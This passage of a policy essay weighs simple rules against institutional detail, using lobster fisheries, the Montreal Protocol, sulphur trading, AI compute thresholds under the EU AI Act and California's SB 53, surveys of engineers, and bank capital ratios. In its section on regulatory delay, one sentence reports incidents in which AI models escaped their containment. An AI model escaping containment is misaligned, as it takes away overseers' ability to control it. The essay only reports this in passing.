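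Where those assumptions hold, Hardin was right. In laboratory experiments, people who make anonymous, independent decisions about a shared resource take too much. So do fishing fleets that deplete one coast and move on to the next. But when experimenters let participants talk face to face between rounds, the participants came close to the best joint harvest, even though talking should make no difference according to game theory.

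The Maine lobster fishery shows how much can depend on a small practical detail. In the 1870s the state made it illegal to harvest egg-bearing females. The rule was simple, general and sensible, but many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway. Later the state began buying egg-bearing females from the owners of lobster pounds, where dealers keep live lobsters. A warden punched a hole in each tail, and anyone caught selling a lobster with a hole could be prosecuted. In 1948 the law switched from a hole to a V-shaped notch, which lasts through two or possibly three moults. Fishers soon began notching egg-bearing females themselves and refusing to sell any lobster that somebody else had notched. They enforced this by destroying the traps of anyone who cheated.

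Maine's lobster stock crashed in the 1920s and 1930s, but by 2000 the state's annual lobster sales had reached $186.1 million. Ostrom attributes the recovery to a combination of conditions. Lobsters survive being thrown back and go on breeding for years, and most stay near the same harbour. The fishers came from families that had lived in the same communities for generations, and they knew who fished where. In the 1980s, outsiders depleted the green sea urchins off the same coast before local fishers or officials took much notice.

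"Do not sell a notched lobster" is a very simple rule, with one input and no exceptions, and it takes no judgment to apply. The law of the 1870s was equally simple, but it relied on a sign that a fisher could remove in minutes. Maine therefore supports the claim that somebody has to know the trade well to find the simple rule that works, but it gives little support to the broader idea that complicated rules are better. Local enforcement also has drawbacks, since a wrongly suspected fisher may lose his traps without a hearing. Ostrom mentions another danger that the fishers' rules cannot deal with. Changes in the wider ecosystem have made the fishery more of a monoculture, so an epidemic could cause a sudden collapse.

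### Seventy approvals

The missing detail discussed so far has been knowledge. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) examines what happens when a policy needs many people to act. Its case is a federal attempt to reduce persistent unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California, in the late 1960s. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* describes the attempt as ambitious and undercut by implementation problems. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book, Pressman and Wildavsky mainly blamed "the complexity of joint action". The programme needed many approvals from many participants, who then had to keep to what they had agreed.

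Pressman and Wildavsky illustrated the difficulty by calculating the chance that a programme gets every approval it needs. If it needs n independent approvals, each with probability p, the chance of getting them all is pⁿ. With 70 approvals at 99 per cent each, this is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about one in six million. The table also gives the chances for fewer approvals.

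| Chance of each approval | All of 10 | All of 35 | All of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 70% | 49% |
| 95% | 60% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.04% | 0.00002% |

Nobody in this model has to be hostile or incompetent. A programme can fail even though every participant is very likely to agree.

Taken literally, the model implies that governments almost never complete complicated programmes, but they do complete them. The planning scholar Ernest Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. Real approvals are rarely independent, since an official may agree because others already have, and managers can ask again after a refusal. If each approver says yes 80 per cent of the time and managers can ask up to three times, with the same chance each time, the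 probability of getting a yes is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The chance of getting all 70 approvals then rises from one in six million to about 57 per cent. That figure is too high, because someone who has refused once is probably more likely to refuse again, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

The arithmetic also gives defenders of simple rules one of their best arguments. If every step can fail, a programme should have fewer steps, and a payment to everyone avoids the steps needed to test people's incomes. The consultations that Weyl wants add steps. A programme that needs 20 approvals, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, has a 36 per cent chance of getting them all. Adding 10 rounds of consultation, each also with a 95 per cent chance, lowers this to 21 per cent. But if consultation raises the chance of each original approval to 97.5 per cent, the programme's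 overall chance returns to 36 per cent. Whether detail helps therefore depends on how much more reliable it makes the other steps.

The steps a rule requires are easy to undercount, because a short rule may leave many of them unstated. The designers of a universal payment can remove the income test by leaving it out of the law, but the payment will still need a register of residents even if the law doesn't mention one.

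### Where the failures should appear

If the defenders of institutional detail are right, simple rules should fail in recognisable places, one of which is measurement. The official figure should still look good for some time after what it represents has begun to deteriorate, as happened in the spruce forests. Evidence from people outside the reporting system should reveal the problem earlier. The prediction would be wrong if the figure and the outside evidence usually got worse together.

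Delivery should fail most often where one organisation relies on another, such as when a benefits office depends on a civil register. Two governments that adopt the same rule should get quite different results if one has good records and trained inspectors and the other does not. Similar results in both places would suggest that the wording of the rule matters more than this position allows.

The last place is appeal. People whom a rule treats wrongly usually find out before the office does, so the same error should keep recurring where they cannot get it corrected. Defenders of simple rules expect appeals to become a route for favours, and the research on doctors who overruled a formula suggests that even honest exceptions can make decisions worse. Records of appeals could help settle this. If appeals supply missing information, successful ones should mostly depend on facts the office did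 not have, such as an unregistered birth, and poor claimants should win about as often as rich ones with equally good evidence. If success depends mainly on having a lawyer or a friend in office, the case for a rule without exceptions is stronger.

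## The case for a simple trigger backed by an institution that can revise it

Defenders of simple rules and defenders of institutional detail disagree partly about how much a rule has to do by itself. Supporters of a middle position would use a crude rule only to decide whom officials look at. A body with staff and expertise would then examine each case and decide what should follow, and someone would have the power to change the rule's threshold once it starts picking out the wrong cases.

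Suppose there are 200 AI models on the market, ten of them dangerous, and a threshold catches 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones (the figures are invented). If the threshold is a cap, it forbids 31 harmless models. If it is a trigger, it leads to 31 unnecessary reviews, which would cost $6.2 million at $200,000 each. A crude measure is therefore much easier to defend as a trigger. But while reviewers can release a harmless model that the trigger caught, they never see the dangerous model that it missed. The trigger therefore needs either a low threshold or another way to bring in models from below it, and both mean more work for the reviewers.

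### Four things a threshold can measure

The chapter on scope in the California Report is the main statement of this position for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. In the chapter, Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four kinds and give an example of each from existing law.

| What the threshold measures | Possible AI version | Example from another field |
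|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with ten or fewer workers need not keep some injury records |
| The cost of the model | Training compute, or money spent on it | US plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
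| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties |

The report first advises governments to choose a measure that fits their purpose. A government that wants to spare start-ups can use company size, and one that worries about misuse can use a model's capabilities. The report then adds three practical tests: how early anyone can know the figure, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A developer who learns only then that a law applies can no longer be required to take care in choosing the training data. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may all decide that it doesn't,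 which the report says happened under an earlier AI law in New York.

Training compute does well on these criteria but is a weak guide to risk. It ignores how widely people use a model, and the same amount of compute yields more capable models as training methods improve. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use it alone, and that it works best as a cheap first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look. A model's test results and user numbers are closer to what lawmakers care about, but experts have not settled which tests to trust, and the developer of an openly released model may not know who is using it.

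More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the report. Those who wrote about thresholds broadly agreed that the thresholds must adapt, but some wanted to keep compute thresholds and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size as triggers, because some leading AI developers have few employees, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Three weeks later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed a company-level trigger designed to avoid this problem. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

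They expect such a trigger to need less updating, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do, and to be easier for legislators without technical training to follow. It would also let a regulator deal with dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might fail to guard a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, an insider might sabotage its safety systems, or the company might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. A regulator of companies also doesn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. It can require each company to report regularly on any new abilities it has found.

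Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where American regulators supervise many institutions as a whole because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. They also warn against using dangerous abilities as the trigger, since that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

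A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They find it harder to answer the objection that models well behind the frontier may one day help people make biological weapons. In that case, they say, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

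Their trigger is also less simple than its dollar figure suggests. The sample definition of AI research refers to the "foreseeable aim" of building a model with reasoning comparable to a typical person's. That is a standard, so someone would have to interpret it before adding up the spending. The trigger would probably also miss a company that builds a powerful model cheaply. Combining measures could limit such gaps, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a compute trigger and still regulate everything the developer does.

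### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gives the best evidence that a crude rule and a power to revise it can work together. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. It took effect in January 1989. Each country had to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in steps to half that level by the end of the 1990s.

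The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials do not have to trace each tank of coolant to its user. It also weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count the same as 80 tonnes of CFC-11.

Halving consumption would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But the treaty requires expert panels to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and member countries can then tighten the schedules without ratifying anything new. Members aim for consensus, but if that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every member six months after official notice, even those who voted against it. In 1990 the members agreed to phase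 out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

This quick procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, members have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They did this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The treaty therefore makes it easy to change a number but harder to change what it applies to. The California Report argues that AI lawmakers should be able to do both.

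The schedules also had exceptions. Developing countries with low consumption got about ten more years, and richer countries paid into a fund, set up in 1990, that covers the extra cost of switching. Members let some CFC production continue for asthma inhalers and made exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that richer countries otherwise had to give up by 2005. That year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. An expert committee reviewed the requests each year, and by 2016 the American exemption was down to about 1 per cent. The exemptions shrank, rather than multiplying as defenders of simple rules would expect, probably because growers had to justify them again each year.

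Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals on the list. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The common schedule gave every government a figure to report and meet, but the original figure was far too weak, and the phase-out came from the revisions.

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that measurements from air-sampling stations showed emissions of CFC-11 rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production under the Montreal Protocol. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. AI regulators have no independent check on training compute comparable to air sampling. CFCs were also easier to regulate in other ways, since a small number of chemical companies made most of them and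 had substitutes to sell.

### The American sulphur market

The US programme to reduce acid rain had a simple rule and strong enforcement, but its regulator could not change the emissions cap. Congress created the programme in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The cap eventually limited sulphur dioxide from power plants to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. The programme started in 1995 with 263 generating units at 110 of the dirtiest plants and expanded in 2000 to nearly all sizeable plants that burned fossil fuels. Each plant received allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, which it could use, sell or save.

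At the end of the year a plant had to hold one allowance for every ton it had emitted. If it was short, it owed $2,000 per missing ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost the same number of allowances from the next year's supply. No official had to decide whether to impose the penalty. A plant that emitted 10,000 tons with only 9,000 allowances would owe $2 million in 1990 dollars and start the next year 1,000 allowances down. Allowances mostly sold for between $100 and $200 in the 1990s, so buying them was much cheaper than breaking the rule.

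This automatic system depended on a good deal of institutional detail. Plants had to measure the gas in their chimneys continuously and send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter. The agency had rules for testing the monitors. If a monitor broke down, the plant had to fill the gap in its data with estimates that became less favourable the longer the fault lasted, which gave owners a reason to repair it quickly.

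Compliance was almost perfect, and emissions fell from about 17.3 million tons in 1980 to 8.9 million in 2007, three years before the final limit applied. The cost was well below most early forecasts. Railway deregulation helped by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper for plants in the Midwest.

Lobbyists got special treatment for particular plants and states in the formulas that shared out the allowances. But the total was fixed, so the EPA had to reduce the other plants' shares. This fits Delmotte's argument that people have less to gain from lobbying when a rule makes others bear the cost, although here the fixed total only limited the damage from lobbying.

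The cap itself became outdated. Researchers found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing far more people than lawmakers had realised in 1990, which justified a much lower limit. A national cap also treated a ton the same wherever a plant emitted it, even if far more people lived downwind of one plant than another. The EPA had no power to lower the cap, so in 2005 it tried to use another part of the Clean Air Act to make plants in eastern states surrender more allowances per ton. In 2008 a federal court held that the agency could not change the value of allowances that Congress had created. The EPA later set separate state limits, and by 2012 the original allowances were selling for less than a dollar. Emissions continued to fall, but mainly because of other rules and cheap natural gas.

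### Who can move the line in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator the power that the EPA lacked. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have capabilities that bring it under the Act's rules on "systemic risk", though its developer can try to show that it falls short of the most advanced models. If this trigger misses a dangerous model, the European Commission can still designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider factors such as test results and the number of business users.

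The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have authorised it to change such details of the law through delegated acts. Under *Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes at any time.

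The Commission has been slow to use it. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In November 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

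California, by contrast, dropped a power to revise its trigger. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, is a hybrid of the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but puts the heaviest duties on those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this power among several changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold, which leaves California, unlike the EU, with no way to cover those models.

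In place of the Attorney General's power, the California Department of Technology must report to the Legislature every year on whether and how to update the definitions. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the state register entry titled *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* already lists a deadline for every year until 2039. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. It says it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is to use, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are very close to the three practical tests in the California Report. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds.

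The recommendations have no legal force, so the Legislature would have to pass a bill, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they pass. A change recommended in January 2027 would therefore normally apply from 2028 at the earliest, whereas an EU amendment could take effect within three to six months of the Commission adopting it. But California has a fixed date for reconsidering the number, which Article 51 lacks. The Montreal Protocol had both a regular review and a quick way to act on the results.

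California's wording may also be harder to change now that it has spread. New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill use essentially the same definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). If California alone changes its definition, a developer could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

### Capture, discretion and delay

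A power to change the threshold gives companies a reason to lobby. Buterin warned that each revision is a chance to favour people whose circumstances are already known, and the history of both laws supports him. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. California lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill. The Californian case also shows that removing the regulator's power leaves the decision with legislators, whom companies can lobby too.

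Supporters of revision answer that good design can make capture harder. Under the Montreal Protocol, neither rich nor poor countries could outvote the other group. A proposal published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, makes a similar argument for a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Developers would be members of the body that makes and enforces their rules, but a government agency would supervise it, and members could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

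Design cannot do much about the shortage of independent experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on carrying out laws like SB 53. By the time it appeared, one author had moved to Anthropic, another to the Californian office that receives incident reports, and one adviser to OpenAI. A regulator would have to recruit from the same small group, though these moves do not show that the advice was biased. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They support a Commission that can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

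Hayek's followers would object to the discretion itself, since a company cannot plan around a decision that officials have not made yet. A trigger partly answers this objection, because the company knows in advance whether officials will examine it. The rest of the answer depends on how clearly the legislature has defined what officials may decide. American courts have become less willing to let federal agencies stretch old statutes. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two of the reasons: the end of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for very important decisions. The EPA lost its power over sulphur allowances in a similar way. Congress would therefore be wise to spell out any power to move an AI threshold, as the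 EU did.

Delay is the most serious objection on the evidence so far. The EU's 2024 AI Act has a good procedure for changing its threshold, but more than two years later nobody had used it. The scientific panel that can send alerts about models below the threshold had no members until June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). It has since helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped their containment, so it began to act before anyone changed the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues defend some patience, arguing that acting too early can entrench bad policies, and they value SB 53 partly for the evidence it will produce. That defence is stronger for new duties than for a threshold that governments and experts already consider out of date.

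One remedy is a definition that can change without a legislative vote. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and wants a US federal centre to develop a similar definition and update it regularly. Developers would lose some certainty, because whether a model counts as advanced could change during training. The sulphur law's penalty rose automatically with inflation, but the government already published an inflation figure that plant owners and regulators accepted, and no measure of AI capability has that kind of acceptance yet.

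## Whether engineers prefer simple universal rules

Weyl and other critics complain that engineers favour simple rules and neglect the work of administering them. The usual examples, such as Sam Altman's support for a basic income, show only that some technologists like some simple rules. To support the general claim, researchers would have to show that engineers like such rules more than other educated people do. There is little evidence for that, and most of it measures something slightly different.

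### What technology founders want from government

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) provide the best survey evidence in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16 per cent, and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, about 70 of whom said they were millionaires.

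The founders were mostly Democrats, and 83 per cent supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year. But 82 per cent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors. Broockman and colleagues asked everyone to choose between tight regulation of business, taxes on the wealthy to pay for social programmes, both, or neither.

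| Preferred combination | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |

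The founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority wanted redistribution without tight regulation. This could reflect a preference for simplicity, since a tax and a payment might replace many separate rules about wages, hours and dismissals. The founders also tended to doubt that the government runs social programmes well.

But Broockman and colleagues did not ask whether people wanted rules with fewer inputs, fewer exceptions or less discretion, and some of the founders' answers suggest that they don't always prefer simple universal rules. Three-quarters of the founders supported federal spending on programmes that benefit only the poor, which usually require officials to check people's incomes. The founders also preferred privately run programmes to government ones, but private programmes have to be administered too. And wanting fewer rules is different from wanting simple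 ones. Seventy per cent of the founders opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company, but they may have had no opinion on how simple a taxi law should be.

Many founders are not engineers. In March 2018 the researchers put the same questions to students at Stanford University, and 57 per cent of computer science majors chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 per cent of biology majors. Computing students therefore seem to differ from other science students at the same university, but because students choose their subject, we cannot tell from the survey whether computing courses change people's views or attract people who already hold them. On unions, the computing students resembled other Democrats, which suggests that the founders' hostility to unions has more to do with running a company than with studying computing.

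### What engineers learn to leave out

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech surveyed engineering students at four American colleges several times during their training, starting in 2003. According to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), she surveyed more than 300 students at a large state school, an elite technical school, a liberal arts college and an engineering-only college. Cech tracked how much importance they gave to professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness.

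Their concern for these things declined during the degree, and UNC Charlotte's summary of the study, *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, notes that it did not return among those who took engineering jobs. The students also thought their programmes treated ethics, policy and writing as less central than mathematics and science. Cech attributes the decline partly to what she calls depoliticization, the belief that non-technical concerns are irrelevant to real engineering (quoted in Glessmer, 2025). She does not think graduates are ignorant of public welfare, but in eCampus News' *Technology and a 'culture of disengagement'* (2014) she describes the knowledge as "kind of bracketed off". Some engineering students told the magazine that their own experience was different.

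Cech's study gives some support to the critics' complaint that engineers underrate implementation, since a student who loses interest in how people use machines may well become an engineer who does so. It doesn't support their claim that engineers prefer simple rules, because she did not ask about rules, and someone indifferent to public welfare has no obvious reason to prefer a simple law. She also surveyed only engineering students, and law or economics students may lose interest just as fast. Seven years later, a team planning a representative survey of American engineers wrote in ASEE Prism's *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021) that there was still little empirical research on how engineers see their responsibilities to the public.

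*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the question of rules, but it offers an argument rather than a measurement. It argues that computer scientists who try to make machine-learning systems fair commit an "abstraction error" when they treat fairness as a property of the software rather than of the whole court or workplace in which people use it.

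Some American courts, for example, use a program to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. Suppose the program recommends detaining 20 per cent of defendants in each of two racial groups (the figures are invented). Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they also detain 10 per cent of the remaining defendants in the first group and 25 per cent of those in the second. The courts then detain 28 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. A designer who tests only the program will miss this difference, because the program treated both groups alike.

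Their second example is an American guideline on job discrimination. If an employer's test passes 50 per cent of men but only 35 per cent of women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, below the guideline's 80 per cent threshold. Legally, this only starts the inquiry. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less. Computer scientists turned the 80 per cent threshold into a mathematical definition of bias and left out the later legal steps.

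Selbst and colleagues trace such errors partly to a wish for portable code, which works in any setting. They say this wish is "ingrained strongly in almost anyone trained as a computer scientist or engineer", but give no survey data to support the claim. If they are right, engineers prefer universality, which is only part of what critics mean by simplicity. A fairness algorithm, such as one that assigns children to schools, can be portable without being simple.

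### Most people add

In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), published in *Nature*, Gabrielle Adams and colleagues report that people asked to improve something tend to add parts, even when removing one would work better. This habit seems to work against simplicity. When a new university president asked for suggestions, only 70 of the 651 that the researchers could classify involved removing something.

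In one experiment, participants had to strengthen a Lego roof that rested on a single brick in one corner, so that it could hold a masonry brick. They earned a dollar for succeeding but paid ten cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner brick and let the roof sit on the layer below. Only 41 per cent did this, compared with 61 per cent of those who were also told that removing pieces was free. Participants could mostly have worked that out for themselves, so Adams and colleagues concluded that many people never think of subtraction, rather than considering it and rejecting it.

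Later results are mixed. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful repeat of the study, in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing it. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults and found no general preference for adding in either the Lego task or a simple pattern task. The Swedes in their sample removed parts more often than the Americans. With so few participants, this is weak evidence about either country, but it suggests the tendency to add varies with the task.

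Engineers also seem to favor adding over removing. In a post on Springer Nature Communities, Leidy Klotz, a member of Adams's team and an engineer by training, recalls building a Lego bridge with his three-year-old son. Klotz reached for a block to raise the shorter tower, while his son took one off the taller tower. Klotz then tried the problem on students who came to see him, and all of them added a block. This is only an anecdote, and he does not say what the students were studying.

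All these experiments gave people an existing object or idea to change. A technologist who proposes a new tax or threshold often has nothing to remove. The findings therefore apply better to how people revise rules than to how they write new ones. If officials usually fix a bad result by adding an exception, a rule will tend to grow more complicated whatever its original author's profession, and an outsider's proposal will look simple by comparison.

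### Other explanations

No published study appears to have given engineers, lawyers, economists and officials the same rule to design and compared the results. Researchers could ask each group to write the conditions for a housing benefit, then count the inputs, exceptions and appeals. They would also have to separate the effects of training from those of setting. *Large Effects of Small Cues* cites the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's suggestion that people follow different norms in different environments, so apparent differences between professions may partly be differences between settings. For example, a lawyer drafting a statute usually has to include an appeals procedure that an engineer writing a blog post can leave out. Without such a comparison, the claim that engineers are unusual remains a hypothesis, and an objection to a particular rule has to rest on how that rule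 works.

Economists like many of the same devices, which is one reason to doubt the hypothesis. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which the government would pay people below a set income a fixed share of the shortfall. If the set income were $20,000 and the share were half, a person who earned $8,000 would receive $6,000. Friedman wanted this formula to replace the existing collection of welfare programmes. In 2019 thousands of American economists signed a statement supporting a carbon tax that would replace less efficient regulations, with the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments. This is close to the combination that most of the technology founders chose. Economists and engineers both habitually work with formal models, and that habit might explain the preference better than engineering does.

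Another explanation is that companies favour rules they can meet cheaply. A start-up may support a threshold it does not expect to reach, while a large company may prefer a long, detailed law because it can afford a compliance department and its smaller rivals cannot. If this explanation is right, preferences will depend on a company's size and business, and its engineers and lawyers will want much the same rules.

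Broockman and colleagues tested for self-interest by asking half of their respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93 per cent approved of Uber's pricing and 96 per cent of the florists', though most of the public thought the florists unfair. The founders were therefore not just defending their own industry. But the test was about markets in general, and a founder can hold sincere views about florists while supporting whichever AI threshold spares his company. Broockman said in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views.

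It is also possible that outsiders from any profession underrate administration. Mike (2023) argues that economists who design institutions overlook the systematic practical knowledge of lawyers, accountants and managers. If outsiders in general do this, we would expect engineers to be naive about running a benefits office but not about maintaining a bridge, and lawyers to make similar mistakes when writing rules for software. Critics of technocracy may have the same problem. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman suggested making it easier for people to leave arrangements they dislike, so that they could rely on their own knowledge. In *Architects and Engineers*, Moore (2021) replies that experts would have to design that system too, and might be tempted to protect it from democratic interference.

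### Engineers for institutions and lawyers for rules

Some of the strongest critics of rigid systems are technologists. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* describes the standard data structures course as a series of exercises in abstraction, with little contact with real data. It also notes that employees can bring a company to a halt by following its rules exactly, because ordinary work depends on people knowing when to depart from them. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two of the computer scientists who wrote the critique of abstraction with Selbst, had earlier helped create the mathematical definition of bias based on the 80 per cent guideline. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that accidents come from failures of control throughout an organisation, including its managers and regulators, not only from broken parts.

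Lawyers have written some of the best-known defences of simple or general rules. Epstein is a law professor, and the American judge Antonin Scalia argued in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) that courts should decide cases by general rules where they can, because weighing all the circumstances each time makes the law unpredictable and leaves judges too free.

Engineers who want simplicity may favor a short standard that requires judgment, rather than the kind of simplicity critics expect. Mary Barra, an electrical engineer by training who became chief executive of General Motors, replaced the company's ten-page dress code with the words "dress appropriately". This was a standard, so managers had to decide what counted as appropriate. According to Open Inquiry's *Too many ‘stupid rules’, too little authority*, some senior managers were reluctant to do so.

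## Whether a single measure survives being used as a target

Goodhart's law is a problem for any simple rule that depends on a single number. Defenders of simple rules rely mostly on banking, where a crude measure predicted failures in the 2007–09 financial crisis better than a more refined one. Critics point to hospital waiting lists in England and school tests in Chicago, where some staff improved the figures without doing a better job.

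### Two ratios for the same bank

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold all its assets and repaid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio does the same, but first multiplies each type of asset by a weight that is lower for safer assets.

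A hypothetical bank has £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets. It holds £20 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero, £50 billion of mortgages with a weight of 50 per cent, and £30 billion of business loans with a weight of 100 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 25 + 30 = £55 billion. The leverage ratio is 4/100, or 4 per cent, and the risk-weighted ratio is 4/55, or 7.3 per cent. The table shows how two decisions by the bank would change these figures.

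| | Risk-weighted assets | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | £55bn | 7.3% | 4% |
| Bank swaps all its bonds for business loans | £75bn | 5.3% | 4% |
| Bank keeps its assets but estimates the mortgage weight at 10% | £35bn | 11.4% | 4% |

The swap makes the bank riskier without changing its leverage ratio. The new estimate raises the bank's risk-weighted ratio by more than half but makes the bank no safer.

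Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, did not let banks make their own risk estimates. It had five risk weights and ran to 30 pages, and a banker could work out the capital ratio with pen and paper. Basel II, agreed in 2004, ran to 347 pages and let large banks use their own models. Haldane and Madouros (2012) reported in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech on the results, that the number of calculations a large bank needed had risen from single figures to several million. Banks often based their credit models on only 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to cover one full crisis cycle.

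### What the ratios predicted

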